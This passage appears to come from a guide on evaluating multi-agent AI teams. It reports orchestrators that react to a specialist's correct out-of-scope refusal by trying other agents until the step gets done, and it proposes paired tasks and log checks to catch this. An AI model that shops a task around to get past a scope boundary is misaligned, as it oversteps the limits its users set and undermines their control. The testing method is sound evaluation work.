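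Tasks that can't be completed within scope may be a bigger problem for teams than for single agents. When a specialist correctly reports that it can't do a step within scope, the orchestrator is left with a failed step, and Triedman and colleagues saw orchestrators respond to refusals by trying another agent. A tester can check for this with two versions of the same task, one with a permitted route and one without. The tester can then use the log to check whether the scope statement survived each delegation or handoff, whether any agent crossed the boundary, and whether the team asked the user for help. In the version without a permitted route, stopping and explaining why should count as the correct result.
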